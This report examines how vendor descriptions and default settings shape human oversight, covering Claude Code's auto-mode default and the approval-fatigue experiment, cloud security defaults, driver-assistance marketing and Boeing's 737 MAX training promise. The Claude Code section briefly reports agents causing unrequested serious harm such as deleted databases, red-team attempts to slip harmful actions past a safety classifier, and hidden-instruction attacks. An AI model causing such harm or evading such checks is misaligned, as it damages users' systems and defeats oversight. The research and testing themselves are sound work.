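Older experiments came closer to what a vendor does, because people received the description along with the AI. Khadpe and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, introduced a chatbot with metaphors that suggested either high or low competence. After using the chatbot, people judged it more favourably if the metaphor had suggested less competence. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, told some people that a mental-health chatbot had caring motives and others that it was manipulative or had no motives. Those who expected a caring chatbot found it more trustworthy and effective. Both studies show that a short description can change what people think of an AI, but neither measured whether people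 caught its mistakes.

Information about AI performance may have a modest effect on delegation. Buteau, in *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, summarises an experiment that gave company founders either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI. Willingness to delegate work to AI alone was about four percentage points higher among founders given the optimistic version. This is a secondhand account from a blog, and the finding concerns what founders said they would do.

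In Wiles's experiment, a fictional employer told managers that ALEX-3 reported to them and appeared on their department's chart. That message described how their company works, whereas a vendor that calls its product a coworker is describing something it wants to sell, so a finance manager has good reason to discount it. At firms without agents on the chart, the label had no detectable effect even when it came from the employer, so a vendor's slogan alone probably has little effect on how well managers there review a document.

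Customers see stronger messaging than the experiment's single paragraph, however. A vendor can put the word "coworker" on every screen for a year and give the agent a name, an account and a friendly manner, as Google's developers did. The managers in Wiles's experiment also knew they were supposed to look for errors, and all of them had documents to review. At the kitchen-fittings firm, 1,700 invoices a month never reach the finance manager. For that firm, whether anyone checks the invoices is a bigger question than how well they check, which is what the experiment measured.

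Vendors' messages more plausibly reach managers through their own firms. For example, a company might add a vendor's "AI accounts-payable specialist" to the finance department's chart, perhaps at a consultant's suggestion, and then tell the manager that the specialist is part of her team. The experiment offers some evidence about this last step. As for the first step, from vendor to chart, Wiles and colleagues cite Microsoft and Amazon marketing that presents agents as extra staff, but they do not report why the 23% put agents on their charts, which a future survey could ask. Some may have copied a vendor's language, while others may only have wanted a record of which software does which job.

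## What happens when the vendor changes the default setting?

A new default setting can change how a manager checks an agent's work even if she hasn't noticed the change or been persuaded that it's a good idea, whereas calling the agent an employee can do so only if she notices the description and believes it. Suppose a vendor wants 100 customers who have never touched their settings to approve fewer actions by hand, and recommends this in a newsletter. If 60 customers read it, half of those agree, and half of the ones who agree change the setting, 15 customers will approve fewer actions. If the vendor changes the default instead, all 100 will, except any who change it back.

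Much of the effect of a default setting comes from inertia. Employers who automatically enrol new staff in a pension plan get far more savers than employers who wait for staff to sign up, even though anyone can opt out. Some customers also treat a default as the vendor's recommendation, which is sensible when the vendor knows the product better than they do.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) wrote about choosing the setting in June, knowing what it did and accepting the blame if it went wrong. Vonk considered the August change different because "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

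### How Claude Code stopped asking

Claude Code used to ask for approval of every file it wrote and every command it ran, unless the user had changed its settings. Anthropic's March 2026 post *Auto mode for Claude Code* still described this as "a safe default", but one that kept users from starting a large task and walking away. The post introduced auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with an automated check that tries to block harmful actions.

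At first, users had to turn on auto mode themselves. Anthropic then made it the default for one group of customers after another. The Pro and Max plans are for individuals, while Team and Enterprise are for organisations.

| Date in 2026 | Whose new sessions start in auto mode |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Claude Code users on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | Claude Code users who reach the model through another company's cloud |
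| 28 September | Claude Code users on every plan and provider |
| Late October | Users of most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

The August change took effect on schedule, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. A week earlier, Anthropic had said in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Enterprise and cloud customers would keep the old default for about another month so that their administrators could review the change. They kept it until late September. Anthropic announced the last step in the table on 22 October, in a note added to the same post.

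People who had already set a different default kept it, though Anthropic might ask them once whether they wanted to switch, and nothing changed where an administrator had fixed the setting for the whole organisation. But according to its changelog, Anthropic added a tip recommending auto mode to some permission prompts on 26 August. On 23 September, it began showing users an estimate of how many recent prompts auto mode could have handled for them.

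According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, by December current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, unless the user or their administrator has chosen otherwise. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, new tasks start with automatic approval on Pro, Max and Team plans, but on Enterprise plans an administrator has to turn it on.

Large companies, which usually have someone whose job is to review such settings, got more time and still get the more cautious default in Cowork. Smaller firms on the Team plan, which may have no such person, got the change first. Anthropic could fairly reply that a mistake at a large company does more damage, but the order still matters for oversight because the firms least likely to examine a default got it first.

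### Did anybody notice?

On 23 November, Ganglani (2026) complained in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* of a quiet change that "may have loosened your team's safety posture without anyone signing off". Auto mode had by then been the default on every plan for eight weeks, but Ganglani still presented the change as news that almost nobody had caught.

Anthropic announced its plans for the change in August, and an earlier version of its documentation describes a notice at the top of the first session to start in auto mode. But the change of 28 September was one of about two dozen lines in the changelog, alongside a new model and an option to show the time above each message. The notice went to whichever programmer opened that session, who may not have been responsible for the company's rules.

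A company's written rules for AI agents can go out of date as soon as the vendor changes a default setting. Hightower, who writes a newsletter on engineering with AI agents, warned readers that if their written control says the developer approves each action, "that control expires today". More precisely, the document still requires the approval, and the company breaks its own rule until someone edits the document or the setting. A gap between written policy and practice could therefore open in the first weeks of a new default, even if nobody at the firm has become less careful.

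### Anthropic's evidence that people were not really checking

Anthropic argued that it was removing a check that had mostly stopped working. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic concluded that many people were approving individual actions by reflex.

The two figures suggest approval fatigue but don't establish it. A high approval rate may only mean that most requests were sound, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Rejecting a plan is also different from rejecting a command. A programmer may reject a plan because she would rather solve the problem another way, but whether to let an agent list the files in a folder is seldom a matter of taste.

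Testing whether people catch bad requests requires knowing which requests are bad, so Anthropic ran an experiment through a research vendor. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were joining a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

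Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. With a sample this size, the margin of error for each figure is only about two percentage points.

The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers refused only six that the check had let through. Placing a tester behind the check would therefore have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943, because the testers also missed the other 110 dangerous commands that the check missed.

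Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is close to a direct measurement of approval fatigue, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say that the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, the people who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

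Even if the decline is real, it is the smaller part of the problem. Early in a session, when the testers should have been reasonably fresh, they still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Showing fewer prompts might bring a tired reviewer back to catching about 17%, which is far too few. Something besides tiredness was wrong, and the experiment can't show what. The testers may not have understood the commands, may have trusted the tool, or may not have cared.

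### A low bar

The testers had little reason to care, because the code was not theirs and they lost nothing by approving the deletion of a database. A programmer who did the same to her employer's database could expect serious consequences. People working on their own systems might well refuse more than 13.6%, but they might also refuse less, because they have deadlines and nobody is evaluating them. The 97% approval rate in real use is consistent with either possibility, so the experiment is better evidence that approval can fail badly than evidence of how often it fails in an ordinary office.

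Anthropic designed the comparison, published it on its blog to justify its product decision, and benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the gap between 14% and 89% is too large for a favorable choice of test commands to explain. But the results don't include how many harmless commands the check would have stopped, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, a customer, about 10% of auto mode sessions had included at least one refusal, which gives a rough idea of how often the check interrupts work.

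A bigger problem is that Anthropic compared auto mode only with approval of every action, the hardest form of oversight to keep up. Auto mode's better result does not show that people add nothing. The experiment did not test a person who sees only the day's five riskiest actions, a colleague with security training, or a prompt that explains in plain words what a command would destroy. Users sent back 39% of plans, which suggests that people do engage when what they see is worth reading.

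The commands were also "clearly dangerous", meaning that a careful reader could see the danger in the text. Many of an agent's mistakes are harder to spot. At the kitchen-fittings firm, the 40 wrong invoices each month look much like the 1,960 right ones, and an automated check without information about the firm's orders can't tell them apart. The 89% figure for commands should not be applied to payments, and Anthropic doesn't apply it that way, stating that the data are specifically for Claude Code. But the October change extended the same default to apps for ordinary office work, so the published evidence for that change is thinner than for the August one.

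### What happened in real sessions

Besides running the experiment, Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

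This answers the complaint about artificial settings, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions in each mode its systems flagged. If there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto ones, then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would be seriously harmful, making auto mode slightly worse. This is plausible because auto mode sessions tend to run longer and so offer more to flag. The people using auto mode that spring had also all chosen it, so they may have been more skilled or working on safer things.

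Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check itself by trying to get harmful actions past it. After Anthropic made repairs, about 7% of those attempts still succeeded, though they were more malicious than anything the agent would be likely to do unprompted. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, hid hostile instructions in material that the agent had to read, and none of its 720 attempts worked in auto mode. But fewer than one in a thousand worked against Anthropic's latest models with no check, so that result is mostly due to the models and offers little support for the new default.

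Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because enthusiasts adopted the mode first. If the mode does cause the increase, people now do their checking in code review, which was already a bottleneck in the LeadDev survey. At Adobe, for example, a team runs the agent in auto mode on pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers receive finished pull requests to review. Engineers can oversee the agent well this way if they have time to read the pull requests.

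### Whose behaviour did the new default change?

Many users had stopped approving individual actions long before August. By June, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. About half of active users, a share growing by about a percentage point a week, had written standing permissions for commands, many of them broad enough to allow nearly anything. People also seem to approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience, as Anthropic's February study of autonomy suggested.

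Auto mode would be an improvement for people who had switched off every check. But making it the default did not help many of them, because Anthropic kept the settings people had chosen themselves. The new default could affect these users only through the one-time question about switching. Users with broad standing permissions did benefit, because auto mode suspends the broadest of those permissions while it runs.

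The people certain to be affected by the new default were those who had never changed the setting. Some of them had been approving requests by reflex, so they lost nothing of value. Others had been reading each request, perhaps because they were new or working on something delicate, and they lost a real check. It is impossible to tell from Anthropic's averages how many people were in this second group.

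All of Anthropic's evidence about safety and settings dates from before 14 August, so none of it measures the effect of the new default. Pro, Max and Team customers got the change about six weeks before most Enterprise and cloud customers, so researchers could estimate its effect by comparing how the two groups' behaviour changed. They could look at how often people went back to manual approval, how carefully people reviewed finished code and how many mistakes reached live systems.

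They would have a clean period of only twelve days, because from 26 August the tip in the permission prompts probably reached many of the customers who were still waiting. The September changes are worse for this purpose, because Anthropic released two new models in the same week. Standing permissions were also already spreading. At the June rate, their share would have risen by about six percentage points between the two dates even if the default had not changed. Only Anthropic has the records needed to adjust for most of this.

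### The advice at the bottom of the page

In the last lines of a post with an estimated reading time of 16 minutes, Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and that customers should still review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In its documentation, Anthropic also recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

This is good advice, and Kunsman at Gusto was already following it. But it reaches customers more slowly than the default did. Everybody who had left the settings alone got the default, while customers use the exception only if they read about it, remember it and recognise when it matters.

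The last of these may be the hardest. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had started on a routine job in a test environment. Even a careful Claude Code user would probably have seen no need to switch to manual approval there.

Anthropic could have put more of the advice into the default. Claude Code already lets customers list actions that always require approval, whatever mode it is in. During setup, Anthropic could ask each new organisation to name its live systems and then require approval for changes to them. A small firm would only have to answer one question, without needing to find the advice first.

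### How cloud companies came to change their defaults

Businesses that keep their data with Amazon, Microsoft or Google already split security work with the vendor under the shared-responsibility model. In Amazon's version, Amazon secures the buildings, machines and networks, and the customer secures what it puts there and controls who can open it. The terms for AI agents divide the work in a similar way.

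The division of responsibility was clear, but customers kept getting their part wrong. In June 2017, a security researcher found details of about 198 million American voters in an Amazon storage area that Deep Root Analytics, a political data firm, had left open without a password. Amazon's storage was private unless a customer opened it, so under the model this was the customer's mistake. That may have been a fair way to assign blame, but it didn't protect the voters. Gartner predicted in 2019 that customers would be at fault in 99% of cloud security failures through 2025.

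Amazon responded in 2018 with a setting that blocks public access to stored files even if somebody later opens them by mistake. In April 2023 it turned the setting on by default for all new storage. Customers who created storage through Amazon's website already got it, so the change mainly affected storage that their own software created without anyone looking at the settings. A company that wanted public files, for example for a website, could still switch it off.

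A simple count of exposed files before and after the change would not show the new default's effect. Amazon did not change the settings on existing storage, which would make up most of the count for years.

For years, Microsoft urged business customers to require a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. By December 2021, only 22% of the customers of its business sign-in service had strong protection of this kind. In October 2019, Microsoft began giving new organisations a package of protections by default, and in 2022 it began extending the package to older customers that had never configured their own. It reported that organisations with the package suffered 80% less account compromise than its customers as a whole, and that most of them left it on.

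The 80% is the vendor's own figure, and the organisations were not a random sample. Attackers may prefer large companies, which tend to write their own sign-in rules. But the result is believable because requiring a second proof of identity is known to work. Microsoft's researchers estimated in 2023 that it cuts the risk of compromise by about 99%. If so, the default helped mainly by giving this protection to people who would not have got round to setting it up.

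The comparison supports one part of Anthropic's case. Insisting that customers are responsible for a check is no use if most of them don't perform it, and a vendor that can see this in its records should probably do something. But Amazon's change required companies to act if they wanted to take the risk of public files, while Anthropic's requires them to act if they want to keep a person approving each step.

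### When should the vendor decide?

A default is likely to improve on customers' own choices when nearly all of them want the same thing and many would fail to set it up themselves. Hardly any business wants strangers to read its customer records or an agent to wipe a disk. Yet Anthropic's evidence suggests that the average person clicking through prompts would let the agent wipe the disk. Turning on an automatic check for such commands by default seems clearly right.

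It doesn't follow that the vendor should turn off human approval by default at the same time. That is a separate decision, and Anthropic's experiment mostly supports the first one. It also supports turning off approval if human reviewers add as little as the six extra commands suggest, but only for dangers visible in the text of a command and only for reviewers with as little at stake as the testers.

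Customers are also likely to notice a default that is too strict sooner than one that is too loose. If Amazon blocks files that a company meant to publish, the website breaks and somebody fixes the setting that afternoon. If an agent's default lets through something it should have stopped, nobody may notice for months. It is therefore safer for a vendor to make a default too strict than too loose. Anthropic would answer that the old default also failed without anyone noticing, because an approval given without reading looks the same as one given after reading. That is a strong answer, and it makes this case a closer call than the one about storage.

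The vendor's judgement is least reliable when the right setting depends on facts about the customer. Suppose the company that sells the invoice agent raises the agent's approval limit from $5,000 to $20,000 in an overnight update, because its records show that managers at most firms approve nearly everything. If 240 of the 300 payments the finance manager sees each month fall between the two limits, she now sees 60. The vendor may be right that she was skimming, but it doesn't know that the firm has only $30,000 in the bank at the end of most months, or that it once paid a supplier twice. The firm's signed policy still requires a person to review every payment above $5,000, and the firm may not learn that it has been breaking the policy until the auditors come back.

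The vendor could instead make her choose, by having the agent show her what she had approved and refused in the past three months and ask her to pick a figure before the new limit applied. Vendors often prefer to announce a change and let customers opt out. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 30 November describe a new way for organisations to give Claude a stream of related work in one conversation. It starts turning on for eligible Team customers on 9 December unless an owner selects "Keep disabled", so an owner who does nothing in those nine days is treated as having agreed.

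Forcing a choice has a drawback too, since people also click through those screens. A manager who has to set a limit once a year might think about it for ten minutes, but if every product asked her to set one every week, she would probably answer as the testers did after their fiftieth prompt.

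## What did the marketing of driver assistance do to drivers' attention?

Carmakers were selling automation that needs constant supervision years before businesses could buy AI agents. With partial automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over without notice. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. The driver may stop watching only from Level 3 upwards, and at Level 3 may still have to take over when the car signals. Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise are both Level 2 systems.

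There is good evidence that confident marketing makes people overestimate what a car with driver assistance can handle. There is weaker evidence that it makes them watch the road less, partly because few of the studies measured where drivers were looking.

### What people infer from a name

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reported a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Interviewers gave each driver the names of two Level 2 systems, chosen at random from five, without the brand or a description, and asked which activities would be safe while each system was running.

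IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of people asked about Autopilot thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other system names. More people also thought it was safe to text or read a book with Autopilot than with the other systems. Six percent thought they could take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

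People who had only the systems' names to go on were more comfortable taking their hands off the wheel with Autopilot than with Super Cruise. Yet Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers do this, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Autopilot drivers were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel, and Tesla's manual called its steering a "hands-on feature".

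The interviewers assigned the names at random, so the differences in answers are unlikely to come from differences between the respondents. But many respondents would have known that Autopilot was Tesla's and heard years of news about it, so the 48% reflects the system's reputation as well as its name. Reputation also influenced the answers to a survey in AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018), in which 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. Neither survey measured how people behaved while driving.

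### One car, two descriptions

The experiment closest to the question about AI agents is *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity that motor clubs support. Singer and Jenness recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, who had never used a Level 2 system. Everyone drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, its logos covered, for about 31 miles on a motorway.

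Half the drivers knew the system as "DriveAssist" and learned about it from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half knew it as "AutonoDrive" and learned about it from materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it would save. In each group, some people read a glossy guide, some watched a video and some went on a demonstration drive with a researcher. Both versions contained the same safety information, but in the AutonoDrive video the driver sat smiling with her hands behind her head, and the narrator hurried through the limitations in a flat voice.

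After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly said they had to pay attention to the road at all times. But the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision in each of the eight dangerous situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. The system probably could not have handled most of them. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or talk on the phone while the system was on.

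| Result | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, soon after switching on | 61% | 81% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, all samples | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all samples | 54% | 70% |
| Knew after the drive that the car does not respond to vehicles beside it | 84% | 44% |
| Took more than five seconds to retake the wheel | 6% | 23% |
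| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

The rows on hands and feet show that the description changed behaviour, but Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel. A driver with folded arms may still be watching the road, and the study's driving measures did not include where people looked.

The best test of attention came near the end of the outward leg, when the car handed back control without warning. The 23% and 6% in the table are about eight drivers and two drivers. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant at the four-second limit that Singer and Jenness used to separate acceptable responses from slow ones. A researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened the longest delays, and some drivers may have been waiting for the researcher to react first. The experiment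 therefore gives strong evidence of inflated expectations but only weak evidence of slower reactions.

Singer and Jenness changed the wording, pictures and tone of voice along with the name, so they can't say how much of the effect came from the name. Changing all of these together may be why their results are clearer than those of Wiles and colleagues, who changed little more than the description of an AI's role and found no average effect on the errors managers caught. A vendor's campaign is more like the full AutonoDrive presentation than a single label.

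People who had watched the researcher use the system on a demonstration drive kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had read the guide and 49% for those who had watched the video. The demonstration group was also the least likely to retake the wheel within four seconds. They had seen the car perform well before using the system themselves, and an uneventful demonstration gives people no practice in noticing a failure.

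### Does experience correct the impression?

After half an hour of driving, the two groups' expectations were closer together, mostly because the cautious group, DriveAssist, had become overconfident. The groups differed on all eight collision questions before the drive and on three afterwards. The AutonoDrive group's answers had not changed significantly, while the DriveAssist group had become more confident on five of the eight. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%.

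The route was an easy motorway, driven in daylight and dry weather, so drivers had few chances to find out that they were wrong. Singer and Jenness suggest that a pleasant drive may have raised people's opinion of the whole system, including the parts they had not tried.

Two longer studies that they summarise help to explain this. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people different descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, and had them use it in a simulator three times over six weeks. People's beliefs became more accurate, and those whose description had left out the problems ended up trusting the system least. In a 2015 study, Beggiato and colleagues followed 15 people through ten drives on a real road over two months. The drivers tended to forget limitations they had learned about but never encountered. Experience seems to correct drivers'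 wrong beliefs when the system visibly fails, but drivers who don't see it fail may forget correct warnings.

A German simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) measured where drivers looked. Those who had read an introduction designed to raise their trust spent more time looking away from the road than those who had read one designed to lower it. They were also slower to take over in an emergency and more likely to crash. This is the most direct evidence in this section that a message can reduce attention. But the simulated car had a Level 3 system, which allows drivers to look away, so they were not neglecting a duty to watch.

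Regular users of real systems also differ in what they consider safe. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* compares users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that something they considered unsafe with the system off was safe with it on, and ProPILOT Assist users were the least likely. IIHS thinks both design and marketing probably contributed to this difference. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song.

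Autopilot had stood out among people who knew only the names, but Super Cruise stood out among people who used the systems. What a product lets people do, and what its advertisements show them doing, may therefore matter more than its name. However, the survey measured opinions, and the users had chosen their own cars. IIHS also notes that most of the Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, which could account for part of the difference.

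### California's case against Tesla

Tesla has had to defend its marketing before regulators and courts. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

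In its early defences, Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them, and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Neither argument had much to do with drivers' attention. Tesla also called the term "self-driving" "aspirational", according to WardsAuto. After the DMV filed its accusations, Tesla changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

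An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. The judge found that the name Autopilot followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026), and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and kept both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

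Tesla also sued to overturn the decision. It argued that nobody could buy or use either system without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous", according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). Tesla added that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor.

Tesla's point about the warnings is serious, and Singer and Jenness's results partly support it, since nearly all their drivers knew they had to pay attention. But the same drivers overestimated what the car could do, even after receiving accurate safety information. Warnings can teach people that they must supervise and still leave them with the wrong idea of what will happen if they don't. If, as Tesla complains, the DMV called no consumers as witnesses, its case adds little evidence about how the names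 affected anyone's driving.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, the first federal jury verdict about such a crash. The damages came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025).

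Tesla blamed McGee alone and denied that the car was defective. McGee admitted he had been wrong to let the phone distract him. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the technology had failed, and that choosing the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia were asking an appeals court to throw it out or reduce the punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

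The 33% is a share of legal fault and doesn't measure how much the name affected McGee's attention. Drivers of cars with no automation also reach for dropped phones. McGee may have been more willing to reach for his because he trusted the system, and that trust could have come from the name, from Tesla's other publicity or from many uneventful journeys.

### Who saw which message?

In a separate lawsuit, California buyers accused Tesla of misleading them about its cars' self-driving hardware. A district judge let thousands of them sue together because they had probably seen the claim on Tesla's website. In October 2026 an appeals court reversed that order because the buyers could not show that everyone in the group had seen it, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Anyone studying AI vendors would also face the problem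 of showing who saw a company's claims. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false, and the drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider whether they can sue as a group (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

Tesla's latest renaming of its driver assistance software might make the effect of marketing easier to study. In October, Tesla began calling the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites (The Munich Eye, *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism*). It did so to help win approval from European regulators, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Its American site still used "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" (钛媒体, *特斯拉弃用“自动驾驶”命名，以争取欧洲监管批准*).

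Tesla could compare how often its cars remind drivers to pay attention under each name. But roads and rules differ between the two continents, and many European buyers will have heard the old name for years. A cleaner test would randomly vary the name and introduction given to new owners in one country, then record where they look while driving over several months.

### How much of this applies to AI agents?

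Both products come with a confident description and a duty to supervise. A large bank should be harder to mislead than a driver, because it has lawyers and purchasing managers to read the small print. The kitchen-fittings firm may not have a lawyer, so it is closer to the driver. But drivers have a stronger reason to pay attention, because they could die if they don't, whereas the finance manager is risking her employer's money. If a brochure can still make people overrate a car they are about to drive, another could plausibly make a manager overrate an invoice agent.

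Overconfidence is easier to identify with a Level 2 car than with an AI agent, because the car always needs an attentive driver. If researchers found that people checked an agent less after seeing a bold advertisement, they would still have to show that the skipped checks had been worth doing.

Cars also monitor whether their drivers are paying attention. If a Super Cruise driver looks away for several seconds, a light on the steering wheel flashes. If the driver ignores the light and the alarms that follow, the car stops and contacts the emergency services. At the kitchen-fittings firm, nothing happens when the manager approves a payment without reading it.

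The finance manager also gets less feedback than a driver. A driver feels the car drift out of its lane, but a duplicate payment looks like any other until somebody compares the records. Suppose the manager checks ten randomly chosen invoices a week from an agent that processes 98% of invoices correctly. Even if she never overlooks a mistake, she will find nothing wrong in about four weeks out of five. Like the drivers on the quiet motorway, she could become more confident every week without learning anything about the invoices that go wrong.

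## Were expert customers such as airlines, hospitals and doctors less easily swayed?

Drivers are mostly amateurs, so they may be a poor guide to how a company treats a vendor's claims. Airlines, hospitals and doctors are a better comparison because they know their fields, deal with salespeople constantly, and have a lot to lose if they believe a false claim.

Vendors could still sway expert customers. The best evidence concerns doctors, whose prescribing changed modestly when their hospitals restricted visits from sales representatives. Vendors' effect on airlines and hospitals is harder to isolate, because costs, regulators and missing information often pushed them toward the same choices as the vendor did.

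### Boeing's promise about pilot training

The Boeing 737 MAX was an update of the 737 NG, which thousands of pilots already flew. Boeing told airlines that these pilots could switch to the MAX after a short computer-based course, known as Level B training, without any time in a flight simulator.

The MAX also had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the pilots could not regain control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

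Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an MCAS failure. The pilots were in effect supervising an automatic system, as the finance manager supervises her invoice agent, and Boeing promised that they would need little preparation.

The US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) gives a detailed history of the promise. In March 2014 Boeing told Ethiopian Airlines in a slide that NG pilots would not need a simulator course. A small note on the slide added that this was "pending 737 MAX certification". Boeing announced the same claim that July, two years before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ruled on the question.

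Boeing also backed the promise financially in a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines. It agreed to pay Southwest $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably, and to pay for any simulator training the FAA required. The House committee calculated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, acknowledged the rebate in his testimony, according to The Daily Herald's *Panel reveals Boeing memos, calls on Muilenburg to resign*.

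A guarantee like this looks more trustworthy than a slogan because the seller loses money if the promise fails. But the payment depended mainly on what the regulator required, not on how well pilots coped with the aircraft. The guarantee therefore gave Boeing a strong reason to prevent a simulator requirement, whether or not pilots needed the training.

In May 2015, the FAA's specialists in Seattle wrote that they disagreed with Boeing's plan to train pilots without a simulator. They listed six systems that might need more training, but MCAS was not among them. After test flights in August 2016, the FAA accepted Level B training, believing that Boeing had resolved its concerns. The specialists did not know that Boeing had given MCAS much more control over the aircraft that March. In 2013, Boeing employees had discussed what would happen if they stressed that MCAS was new, and one wrote that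 "there may be greater certification and training impact".

### The airlines that asked for more training

Airlines outside the United States could still ask for more than the FAA required, and a few considered it. In June 2017, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, told one of them that there was "absolutely no reason" to require a simulator. He asked "what is to be gained by a 3 hour simulator session" and warned that a requirement would be "quite burdensome to your operation". That week, he complained to a colleague that Lion Air might want a simulator "because of their own stupidity". In December, he boasted that he had made a foreign airline "feel stupid" for trying to add training.

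The Boeing messages are the closest thing to direct evidence that a vendor talked an expert customer out of a precaution. But they come from Boeing's side, and an employee's boast to a colleague doesn't prove that he changed the airline's mind.

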